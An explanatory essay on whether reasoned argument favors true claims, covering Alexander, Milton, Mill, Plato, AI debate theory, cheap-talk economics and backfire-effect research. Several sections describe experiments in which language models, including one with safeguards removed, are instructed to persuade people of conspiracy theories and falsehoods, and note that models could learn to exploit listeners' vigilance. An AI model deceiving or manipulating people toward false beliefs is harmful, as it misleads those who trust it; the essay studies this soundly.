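# Does argument favor truth when AI systems argue for false claims?

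## What it means to say that argument favors truth

Argument favors truth if reasoned argument works better for true conclusions than for false ones, so that people who argue more end up, on the whole, closer to the truth. This belief is old and widely held. A researcher can test it by instructing the same AI system to persuade one person of a true claim and another person of a false one, then comparing how far each person's view moves. If the belief is right, the person who heard the case for the true claim should move further. If both move equally far, the persuasion came from the AI system's skill, and the truth of the claim gave no extra help.

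The AI systems in these experiments are large language models ("models" for short), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very large amounts of text until they can hold a conversation. Below, the persuader is the person or model assigned to argue for a position, and the listener is the person whose belief the researcher measures.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The terms now used to discuss this belief come from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander was answering writers who had concluded from the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election that facts and logic persuade few people, and who recommended better stories and stronger emotional appeals instead. He replied that stories and appeals work equally well for every side. A health agency can commission a moving documentary about a smoker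 with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can commission an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Martin Luther King and Hitler both made persuasive emotional appeals. Violence is the clearest example, because being right doesn't make anyone better at fighting. Alexander called these tools symmetric weapons, and he thought a side that relies on them can expect to win about half the time, by luck.

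An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. Alexander's candidate was logical debate. People with a correct position, he argued, can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and invoke more compelling moral principles, and logic done properly can only prove true things. (That last point needs true premises as well as valid steps. Faultless reasoning from an invented fact can end in a false conclusion.)

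Alexander claimed this advantage only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he conceded that these "may or may not ever happen in real life". The same essay lists minimum standards for a potentially productive debate: two people with opposing views talk to each other, both have chosen to be there, each accepts that the other might be right, no audience is keeping score, and they stay on one agreed subject. Even then he expected progress to be very slow and the victories partial. He has not grown more hopeful about engineering such conditions. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he explained that he always turns down grant applications from projects that aim to "solve debate" because real debates almost never break down into arguments that anyone could map.

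The claim is hard to refute with that condition attached, because true conclusions would win almost by definition among perfectly wise listeners. The interesting question is how much of the advantage remains when ordinary listeners face a persuader instructed to win. A model ordered to argue one side falls short of Alexander's standards, because no reply from the listener will lead it to change sides. A finding that such a model persuades equally well for true and false claims would therefore not refute his claim about the ideal case, but it would count heavily against the belief as most people hold it, without the condition.

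Two years later, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander raised the possibility that the asymmetry sometimes favors the false side. He still supposed that unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would lead people to the truth, but each additional hour of study need not bring them closer to it. His example was his own opinion on the minimum wage. At fifteen he supported it because poor people need money. At twenty he opposed it because introductory economics predicts lost jobs, and at twenty-five he supported it again after reading a couple of studies. At thirty he knew of large research reviews and surveys of economists on both sides, and was "hopelessly confused". When the easy arguments favor one side and the hard ones favor the other, a conscientious student will switch sides several times and may well stop at the wrong one. Alexander called the worst cases epistemic traps,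 questions on which more study makes a person more wrong until some point that perhaps nobody has reached.

Public debate that leaves little room for explanation also favors the side whose case is quicker to state, which may not be the correct side. Alexander thinks that quintupling the pay of members of Congress and cabinet secretaries would cost about two dollars a person and repay itself many times over in better decisions. He also thinks he would lose that argument on Twitter or daytime television, where a one-line reply about starving single mothers beats a paragraph of explanation. His example illustrates the problem even if he is wrong about congressional pay. LessWrong's wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records Davis Kingsley's more general warning that a method can be asymmetric in favor of the people who are in the wrong. Alexander denied that any of this amounted to renouncing rationality.

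The size of the asymmetry matters to anyone deciding whether to listen at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an older essay that he reposted on the blog, Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concluded that in ancient history a convincing argument was no evidence for him, and that he should stay with the professional consensus. The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

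odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. If convincing arguments turn up twice as often for true claims as for false ones, hearing one should raise the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent. If they turn up equally often, the listener should stay at 20 percent however good the argument sounds.

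### Milton and Mill

The belief is much older than its present name. In 1643 the English Parliament required printers to obtain a license, and in 1644 the poet John Milton appealed to Parliament to reconsider, according to Stephen Solomon's *History Speaks*, a page on the history of free speech. In *The Areopagitica*, Milton pictured Truth and Falsehood as wrestlers and asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" He wrote that Truth needs only room to win, not stratagems or licensing. His confidence was partly religious, as he ranked the strength of truth next to that of God. Cambridge University Library describes the freedom he asked for as "partial and restricted". The phrase "free and open" limits his claim in the same way that "ideal conditions" limits Alexander's.

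Two centuries later John Stuart Mill was less optimistic. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought that truth has no inherent power against the dungeon and the stake, but that people will keep rediscovering a true opinion after others suppress it, until it reappears in a tolerant age and gathers enough support to survive.

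That passage concerns force. Mill was more hopeful about discussion, writing that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", provided that somebody brings the facts forward and explains what they mean. His hope rested on people's ability to correct their mistakes if they keep hearing objections. He did not rely on the average listener's judgment, since he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He also distinguished mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, from morals, religion and politics, where a person has to weigh two sets of conflicting reasons. On these latter subjects, a capable advocate will always find something to say for the false side.

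### How an experiment measures the advantage

Milton and Mill could not measure how much argument favors truth. Researchers now try to measure it as the truth advantage, which is how much more a persuader shifts people's beliefs toward a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, under the same conditions.

Suppose 200 people are unsure whether an astronaut standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, which is in fact impossible. Each person rates the claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). A computer then randomly assigns each person to talk with a model instructed to argue either that the wall is visible or that it is not. Both groups talk with the same model. Afterward everyone rates the claim again, and the difference between a person's two ratings is the belief change. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that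 heard the false case ends at 61 while the group that heard the true case ends at 36, the model moved people 11 points toward the falsehood and 14 points toward the truth. The truth advantage is 14 − 11 = 3 points.

Random assignment makes the comparison possible. If listeners chose their own conversation, those who already half believed the wall was visible would tend to choose the persuader who agreed with them, and the two groups would differ before any argument began. Listeners' starting beliefs also matter, because someone who begins at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this design with 3,996 Americans, each of whom was asked to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. People near the middle of the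 scale have room to move both ways. Choosing them also avoids comparing committed believers with committed skeptics, who differ in many other ways.

A 3-point advantage for truth is weak evidence in a study with 100 people in each of two groups. If individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5, so the result is compatible with no advantage or a small one for falsehood. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.2 to 4.8. A small study can therefore miss a real advantage, and a result of "no significant difference" may still be compatible with an advantage of several points.

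The comparison can also mislead if people's beliefs drift during the study regardless of what the persuader says. Suppose that spending ten minutes on the question makes people 2 points more doubtful. Persuasion then accounts for 12 points of the 14-point fall, and the 11-point rise is 13 points of persuasion minus 2 points of drift. The apparent 3-point advantage for truth becomes a 1-point advantage for falsehood. Researchers could measure this drift with a third group that talks with the model about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues left that group out because earlier studies with the same method had found essentially no belief change in it.

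Models make this test practical because human persuaders are hard to hold constant. People tend to argue better for what they believe, get tired, and differ in skill. With a model, the researcher can change only the assigned side in the instructions, repeat the conversation a thousand times, and keep a full transcript for checking. But developers train many models to avoid falsehoods, so researchers have to check model compliance, meaning whether the model actually argued for its assigned side. If it refused or hedged only on the false side, the gap between the groups would reflect the developer's rules rather than the power of true arguments.

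The design requires someone to know which side is true before the experiment begins, which steers researchers toward questions with settled answers. A larger sample doesn't remove this limit. Alexander complained in 2017 about treating vaccine denial, where one side is obviously right, as the model for all human disagreement. Experiments on conspiracy theories have the same problem. They show whether truth helps a persuader when the truth is already public knowledge, and the results may not carry over to disputes where the evidence is thin and experts still disagree.

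### Five meanings of the claim

The 3-point gap in the example is a difference in average belief change, which is only one of five things "argument favors truth" can mean. People who defend argument as a fairer way to persuade people than advertising seldom say which one they mean.

A larger average belief change is the meaning closest to Alexander's word "weapon", and the easiest to measure. But an average doesn't show how the change is distributed among listeners. The average is 10 points if ten listeners each move 10 points, and also if two move 50 points and eight don't move, but in the second case two people have changed their minds.

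The claim that argument favors truth can also mean that arguments for true claims produce more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model with its safeguards removed lowered belief in the chosen conspiracy theories by 12.1 points on average when it argued against them and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 16 percent of the listeners who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case in favor. Truth therefore had a clear advantage in the number of very large changes, though not in the average change. The researchers looked at the full distribution only after the fact, so this advantage deserves somewhat less confidence than a result from a planned comparison.

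In a third sense, argument favors truth if the true beliefs it produces last longer than the false ones. Two people may leave their conversations with a model equally convinced, one of a truth and the other of a falsehood, but over the following weeks the second may keep hearing from friends and news reports that contradict what the model told her. A study could then find no truth advantage on the day of the conversations and a large one two months later. If the false story was more memorable, the false belief could instead last longer, so researchers need a follow-up survey to find out which happened.

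Believing a claim is also different from sharing it. Someone may come to think a rumor fairly likely and still not share it under their own name, which would slow its spread even though the persuader succeeded. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on what people wrote, while conversations in favor of one had little effect. Mock posts are weaker evidence than what people publish under their own names.

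The fifth meaning, which comes from Mill, is that opinion converges on the truth over many conversations and many years. This can fail even when every conversation favors truth. Assume for simplicity that belief changes add up, and take the earlier example, in which the true side gains 14 points per conversation and the false side 11. Opinion then moves toward the truth only while the false side holds fewer than 14/11, or about 1.27, times as many conversations as the true side. A false side that holds a third more conversations therefore cancels the advantage. Costello and colleagues observe that models can now produce arguments with almost no effort, and they infer that persuasiveness becomes the key factor. That holds if both sides produce similar numbers of arguments. If the false side is willing to produce many more, a truth advantage of a few points will not be enough to move opinion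 toward the truth.

People can also converge on the truth when true claims have no advantage in any conversation, because they learn from things other than arguments, such as whether a bridge stands or a promised cure works. On Mill's account, a true opinion can lose every dispute for a century and still eventually win acceptance, because the facts that led the first person to it remain for others to find.

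## Why true conclusions might be easier to argue for, and where that reasoning can fail

The facts that let people rediscover Mill's suppressed truths are also the usual reason for expecting the true side to win the dispute itself. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. True conclusions have more and better evidence behind them than false ones.
2. Listeners respond to the strength of evidence and can tell strong arguments from weak ones.
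3. False positions are harder to defend without contradiction.
4. So if two persuaders are equally skilled, the one arguing for the true conclusion will move listeners further.

The claim that true conclusions are easier to argue for is about averages, so a persuasive liar or an inarticulate expert doesn't refute it. But good evidence helps a persuader only if it reaches the listener and the listener recognizes it as good, and either condition can fail.

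### Selecting and inventing evidence

It is close to a mathematical truth that true conclusions have better evidence behind them, as long as nobody selects the evidence. For example, suppose a trial of a plant extract has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the extract lowers blood pressure and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each positive result doubles the odds that the extract works (80 ÷ 40), and each negative result cuts them to a third (20 ÷ 60). If the extract works, twenty trials will typically give 16 positive and 4 negative results, which together multiply the odds by 2¹⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 809. If it doesn't, they will typically give 8 positive and 12 negative results, which divide the odds by about 2,076. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all twenty trials will favor the correct conclusion about 97 times in 100.

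A persuader with ten minutes will describe perhaps five trials, all positive. The persuader on the true side has 16 positive trials to choose from and the one on the false side has 8, so both have enough. A listener who takes the five for a fair sample will multiply the odds by 32 in either case, going from 50 percent to 97 percent. The truth advantage is then zero, even though neither persuader has lied and the evidence as a whole strongly favors the truth.

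An opponent would help, though less than one might hope. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a mathematical game in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. The judge revises beliefs correctly but has patience for only N arguments from each side. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the judge's final belief follows from a simple sum:

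final log odds = starting log odds + strength of the N best arguments for − strength of the N best arguments against

Suppose the extract in the example works and each side gets five turns. One side presents five positive trials, which multiply the odds by 32. The other presents all four negative trials, which divide the odds by 81, and has nothing relevant left to add. The judge's probability that the extract works falls from 50 to 28 percent, so the judge leans the wrong way. With sixteen turns each, the judge would end at odds of 809 to 1 that it works. In a short debate, the side whose few best arguments are stronger wins, even if the other side has more evidence in total.

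A liar has an even easier task, because a liar can invent whichever positive trials the listener would find most convincing. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because an opponent can point out a lie, and the judge can then test it and penalize the liar. Someone talking alone with a model has no opponent to do this. Between people, the fear of being caught deters some lies. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by models, note that models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that usually deter human liars. The company behind a model does have a reputation to lose, which is one reason companies train models to avoid falsehoods, but that training offers no protection against somebody who has removed it.

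### How well listeners judge

Selection and invention work only on listeners who fail to notice them, and some psychologists think people notice a good deal. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They compare these to the way people walk through a crowd, trusting strangers not to bump into them while still paying some attention to where everyone is going. Epistemic vigilance involves judging both whether the speaker is competent and honest and whether the claim fits what the listener already believes.

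One of the group, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, later made the case in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he argued that people would have evolved to stop listening to each other if listening had done them more harm than good on average. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human who points to where something is. Humans take in vastly more information from each other, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. He also cites experiments in which most people give a wrong answer to a small logical or mathematical problem with great confidence, but change their minds quite easily when somebody shows them the correct argument.

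Sperber and colleagues propose that reasoning exists mainly so that speakers can produce arguments that convince others and listeners can evaluate them. This would explain why people look mostly for reasons that support their own view, since they can leave the objections to their audience. When people with different views all want the right answer, this bias saves effort, because each person searches for one side's arguments and examines everyone else's. But in a group that already agrees, nobody examines the arguments, and the members tend to become more extreme.

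The premise that argument favors truth would be hard to deny altogether. Alexander pointed out in 2017 that people who believe facts and logic don't work on anyone presumably reached that belief through facts and logic. But his argument only shows that listeners do somewhat better than chance. He called truth a weak signal, and thought many people would have to average their judgments before it became clear. Averaging removes errors that differ from one person to the next, but it doesn't help if everyone has heard the same skillful case for the same falsehood.

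The evolutionary argument has a similar limit, since it concerns the average over everything a person hears. If nine messages in ten each benefit the listener by 1 unit and the tenth does 5 units of harm, listening is still beneficial overall (9 − 5 = 4). Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are much less gullible than their reputation, but finds it far less persuasive that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The distinction matters here because people might meet models ordered to defend falsehoods so rarely that general trust would remain sensible, even if those models deceived them.

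Listeners also can't check facts mid-conversation. According to Sperber and colleagues, they can compare a new statement with the few background beliefs that came to mind as they understood it, because searching all of memory would take too long. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you notice the conflict because you know how long medical training takes. You then have to trust Lucy less or give up the belief about Gil. An invented trial of a plant extract creates no such conflict, because most people have no beliefs about trials of plant extracts.

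A persuader can also influence which beliefs come to mind. Sperber and colleagues describe a conversation in which Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She gets Andy to consider her conclusion by reminding him of something he may well have already known. They rightly present this as the normal and useful function of argument, but the remark would work the same way if Barbara knew that Steve went to New York to see his dentist.

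Some truths are counterintuitive. Mercier's example is vaccination, which involves putting something related to a disease into a healthy baby. He thinks this seems wrong to many people before they hear any arguments, and that their stated objections vary from place to place because people pick them up afterward. Checking a claim against prior beliefs helps the true side only where those beliefs are mostly right.

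### Plato's objection

Plato thought that an ignorant speaker would beat a knowledgeable one before most audiences. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, from the early fourth century BC, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as physician, the orator would get the job. Socrates makes him concede that the orator's advantage depends on the crowd's ignorance and would disappear among people who know medicine. Later Socrates says that if a pastry cook and a doctor had to compete before children over who understands good and bad food, the doctor would starve to death.

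Gorgias's skill served a true conclusion in the sickroom, since the patients presumably did need treatment, but a false one in the assembly. Plato's objection, in Alexander's terms, is that rhetoric is a symmetric weapon whenever the listeners don't know the subject, and people mostly ask for advice on subjects they know little about.

The usual reply is that people who can't evaluate medical claims can still judge which doctors to trust. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which even three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. Medical licenses, cross-examination and peer review apply the same principle on a much larger scale. Mercier likewise expects people to cope with large amounts of machine-written text by relying on newspapers and colleagues they already trust.

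This reply is weaker when the speaker is a model. Someone who has found a model accurate on recipes and tax forms has good reason to trust it on blood pressure. If a third party has since instructed it to argue for the extract, its past accuracy is no longer a reason to believe it, but the model may sound the same as before. Developers can also train models directly on whether readers were persuaded. Jones and Bergen worry that such models could learn to exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance that no human persuader has found, though their review presents this as a possibility rather than a finding.

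### Keeping a false story consistent

Truth has an advantage that doesn't depend on the listener's expertise. True statements never contradict one another, so an honest speaker doesn't have to remember what she has already said. A liar has to keep each new statement consistent with all the earlier ones and with whatever the listener knows. Ten statements can conflict in 45 pairs, and twenty statements in 190. Sperber and colleagues remark that when a truth and a falsehood would serve a speaker equally well, the truth may be preferable because it is easier to manage.

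Kovařík and Carey describe how a judge could use debaters' commitments to decide between them. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. Their answers become more specific until one of them contradicts an earlier statement or makes a claim that the judge can settle by looking at the pixel. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. Getting them depends heavily on an opponent who keeps asking questions. A listener who simply agrees will get few commitments from a persuader, who can make even fewer by staying vague.

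Models probably weaken this premise in another way. Human liars contradict themselves partly because they are nervous and can't think of details fast enough, but a model can draw on a great many details and has an exact record of the conversation so far. It can also avoid contradiction by arguing only from true statements, as in the selective account of the twenty trials.

Consistency also doesn't help when the true side has more to explain. Kovařík and Carey give the example of a question that asks whether every one of K conditions holds. One such claim would be that all ten doors of a warehouse are locked, where each door is as likely to be locked as not. If the claim is true, the honest debater has to show the judge all ten doors. After seven, the judge still gives the claim only one chance in eight, and the opponent only has to avoid helping. If the claim is false, the honest debater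 can win by showing a single open door. The debater who argues that not all the doors are locked therefore has the advantage, whether or not that is true.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one side can raise an objection that sounds fatal but has a good answer, so the honest side spends its next turn answering it. In a harsher version, answering a single objection takes many turns, and the judge loses patience first. Kovařík and Carey prove that honest answers win when each debater has at least as many turns as the question has relevant facts. With one turn too few, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. For questions like the warehouse one, that is a worst case, and it shows only that honest answers are no longer guaranteed to win. Still, few real disputes are short enough for the guarantee to apply.

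### When silence gives a persuader away

Listeners who know nothing about blood pressure may still know that a speaker wants to sell them an extract. Economists have worked out that what a listener can learn from a self-interested speaker depends mainly on whether the listener can verify what the speaker says.

Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman who knows the quality of his product. He can't lie, because the buyer can verify any statement, but he can keep quiet. Suppose quality is graded from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A buyer who hears nothing might assume the average, 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 will show their grade. The buyer then realizes that silence means 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so a salesman with a 3 has reason to show his too. Silence now means 1 or 2, so the salesman with a 2 also speaks up. In the end only a salesman with a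 1 stays silent, and he gains nothing by it because the buyer can infer his grade.

The same logic protects the listener in the blood pressure example. If she knows that there were twenty trials, and that the persuader has all the results and can't forge any, then seeing only five positive trials should make her assume that the other fifteen were negative. The persuader therefore has to show every positive trial. If the claim is true, there are 16, so she infers 4 negative results and reaches odds of 809 to 1 in its favor. If it is false, there are 8, so she infers 12 negative results and rejects it. In both cases she reaches the conclusion she would have reached by reading all the trials. Kovařík and Carey's game assumes a judge who ignores the possibility that debaters choose their evidence strategically, so that judge lacks this defense.

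But this defense works only if the listener knows how much evidence exists, can check what the persuader shows her, and is sure that he has seen the rest. If he might never have heard of the other trials, his silence has an innocent explanation, which a dishonest persuader can exploit.

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when speaking takes no effort and carries no penalty, and the listener can verify nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) asks how much an expert can convey under these conditions to someone whose interests differ from the expert's. In its best-known example, the expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, which can be thought of as the right dose of a drug. The patient wants to take exactly that dose, while the expert wants the patient to take a fixed amount more. Each one's loss grows with the square of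 the gap between the dose taken and the dose they want, so large gaps matter much more than small ones.

Suppose the expert's bias is 0.1. He can't credibly report the exact dose, because a patient who believed exact reports would hear inflated ones. The most he can convey is whether the dose is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", and the patient responds by taking 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. This is stable because an expert who knows that the right dose is exactly 0.3 would like the patient to take 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he is indifferent between the two words. If the right dose is below 0.3, he prefers to say "low", and if it is above 0.3, he prefers to say "high". Once the bias reaches 0.25, he can't credibly convey even this, and the patient should ignore him.

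A persuader under orders to win recommends the extract whatever the trials found, so its bare assertions carry no information about whether the extract works. A patient who knew about the orders would disregard what it said. Neither the true side nor the false side would then persuade anybody, because the patient has no way to tell an honest expert from a liar.

Real conversations with models fall between the salesman's case and the expert's. A listener can follow a proof or a calculation step by step, and she can compare a claim about her own town with what she has seen there, but she can't inspect a clinical trial without leaving the conversation. If this reasoning is right, the truth advantage should be largest when an argument contains everything a listener needs to check it, as with the logic problems Mercier mentions, and smallest when it relies on reports she has to take on trust.

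### How much a convincing argument should count

Most listeners don't try to work out what the speaker is hiding. They move some way toward a case that sounds convincing, but how far they should move depends on the speaker's skill.

Start with a claim that is as likely true as false, and a weak persuader who can build a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. After hearing a convincing case, the listener should, by Bayes' rule, believe the claim with probability

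0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.30) = 75 percent.

Now replace the weak persuader with a strong one, who manages a convincing case for 99 percent of true claims and 95 percent of false ones. The same calculation gives

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51 percent.

The strong persuader's case may sound just as good as the weak persuader's, but it is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A listener who has only met weak persuaders will react the same way to both and end up 75 percent confident. That confidence is right for the weak persuader, since three quarters of the claims she hears it argue convincingly are true, but for the strong persuader barely half are.

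A listener facing a strong persuader is right to respond with the "epistemic learned helplessness" that Alexander adopted toward ancient history. But that listener will also ignore the rare correct argument against an accepted view, which is why Alexander was glad that some people never learn this helplessness.

Suppose that, for a listener in this example who hasn't adjusted, a convincing case raises belief by 25 points, from 50 to 75, and an unconvincing one leaves it unchanged. The weak persuader then raises belief by an average of 22.5 points for true claims (90 percent of 25) and 7.5 for false ones, a truth advantage of 15 points. The strong persuader raises it by 24.75 and 23.75 points, an advantage of 1. The advantage nearly disappears because the weak persuader was already convincing for most true claims and had much more room to improve on the false ones.

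More skill does not have to make a persuader's convincing cases less informative. Suppose a persuader who could make a convincing case for 60 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones improves to 99 percent and 60 percent. He is now more persuasive, and a convincing case from him should raise belief to 62 percent instead of 55. This could happen if skill consisted mostly of finding good evidence and explaining it clearly, which helps only when good evidence exists. If skill consists mostly of making any story sound plausible, convincing cases should become less informative, as they did for the strong persuader. The last step of the original argument assumes that the two persuaders have equal skill but doesn't specify which kind. Experiments that vary a model's skill are one way to find out which kind models have.

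## Whether people move toward the evidence: factual corrections and the backfire effect

The comparison of weak and strong persuaders assumed that evidence moves listeners at all. For much of the 2010s, many journalists and political scientists doubted that it does in politics. They thought that people become more attached to a belief when they encounter a fact that contradicts it. If that were common, an honest speaker would often do better to keep quiet, and more argument would move people committed to a false belief further from the truth.

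### How corrections came to look useless

The idea of a backfire effect predates the 2010s. Guess and Coppock (2018) recount in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that researchers studying an American presidential campaign noted in 1944 that some voters who resented a message moved away from it. The standard demonstration came in 1979, when the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students on both sides of the death penalty debate the same mixed research on whether executions deter crime. Both sides reported becoming more convinced of their original views. The usual explanation was that people accept welcome evidence at face value and argue hard against unwelcome evidence.

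Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested whether something similar happens when a newspaper corrects a politician. In fall 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group of students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active program to make them when the United States invaded. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with the statement that Iraq did have such weapons but that Saddam hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

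Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22 percent of those who did not see the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 13 percent of those who did. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement was 32 percent without the correction and 64 percent with it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue against an unwelcome fact think of so many arguments for their own view that they end up more convinced of it than before.

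The following spring they ran more experiments, with 197 students. One corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, and the correction backfired again. Among the 60 conservatives, 36 percent agreed with the claim without the correction and 67 percent agreed with it after reading the correction. Other students' agreement hardly differed between the two conditions. Attributing the article to the New York Times or to Fox News made no detectable difference. Another experiment tested a liberal misperception, that Bush had banned stem cell research, and found no backfire. The correction (Bush had restricted only federal funding) reduced the false belief among moderates and conservatives and had no significant effect on liberals. In a second version of the Iraq experiment, with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had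 the weapons, the opposite of the first result. A fifth experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, produced no substantive findings and appears only in a footnote.

The correction backfired in two of the five experiments, and the samples were small. If the 33 conservatives in the first experiment split about evenly between the two articles, the 32-point difference amounts to about five students, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 64 points. But the effect was statistically significant in Nyhan and Reifler's own test, which used the whole five-point scale. They concluded only that corrections may fail and can sometimes strengthen a false belief among the people most inclined to hold it.

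Most readers drew a much stronger conclusion. ABC News summarized the research as showing that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) found more than 300 news articles that mentioned the effect together with Nyhan's or Reifler's name, and noted that researchers had cited the 2010 paper four times as often as any other article its journal had published in a decade. Wood recalled in the IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* that when he and Porter began working on misinformation, the consensus was that corrections made people more entrenched in their false beliefs.

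### Looking for backfire in larger samples

Wood and Porter repeated the 2010 design on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections of misleading statements by politicians of both parties. The corrections covered 52 issues, chosen because they were polarized and so likely to show backfire if it existed. No correction backfired. *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post about the study on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, reports that corrections produced statistically significant shifts toward the facts on a similar share of issues for liberals (85 percent) and conservatives (83 percent), and on 96 percent for moderates. These percentages don't measure how far anyone moved, since even a small shift can be statistically significant in a large sample.

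An early draft had contained one exception. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that Wood and Porter had by then tested 36 topics on 8,100 people and seen a backfire only on the Iraq weapons, and that simpler wording then changed that result. Wording may have mattered because the original survey statement included a way to explain the missing weapons. A student could read that Iraq had no weapons by the time of the invasion and conclude that Saddam must have hidden or destroyed them. Nyhan and Reifler had wondered whether their simpler second question left people less room to argue back.

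Nearly all of this work concerned Americans. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In September and October 2020, they tested 22 fact-checks by randomly assigning which participants saw them and then asking what participants believed. One of the false claims was that salt water kills the virus that causes Covid-19. Porter and Wood reported that fact-checks reduced false beliefs by similar amounts in all four countries, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Fact-checking organizations helped set up the study and had an interest in the result. But they decided beforehand to publish the findings whatever the outcome, as one of them recounts in Full Fact's *Fact checking works*.

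Because backfire is so hard to reproduce, some of the original findings may have been measurement errors. Someone with no firm opinion on whether Marmite, the British yeast spread, contains meat might rate her belief in the claim 3 out of 10 today and 6 three weeks later. If she is corrected in between, the correction will seem to have backfired. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how often this happens. In two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated 21 false and 21 true claims from 0 to 10. After each rating, one group learned whether the claim was true and read a short explanation that cited a reputable source, while the other group got no feedback. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

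In the first experiment, on the average false claim, 13 percent of people who received a correction raised their rating by two points or more, compared with 24 percent of people who received none. Without the uncorrected group for comparison, the 13 percent would look like substantial backfire. For every claim in both experiments, increases this large were at least as common among uncorrected people as among corrected people.

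The less stable a claim's ratings were when nobody corrected it, the more often correcting it seemed to backfire. The correlation between stability and backfire was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Corrections were no more likely to backfire for claims that people considered important or believed strongly at the start. That counts against the theory that corrections backfire because people are protecting cherished beliefs, although the sample was not chosen to include committed conspiracy theorists.

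Swire-Thompson and colleagues list eight earlier studies that did not find or could not reproduce a backfire effect driven by people's worldview. The other suspected cause was familiarity, since a leaflet that repeats a vaccine myth to deny it could make the myth easier to recall and therefore easier to believe. Ecker and colleagues (2020) found substantial evidence against this. People who saw a new false claim together with its correction held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither.

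The corrections in the three-week study had large effects. At the end, people in the corrected group rated the false claims about 1.2 standard deviations lower than the other group had on first seeing them. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, showing that corrections moderately improve factual beliefs. The improvement is smaller for real-world politics, and the published average may be too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Nyhan now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice".

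### Persuasion in parallel

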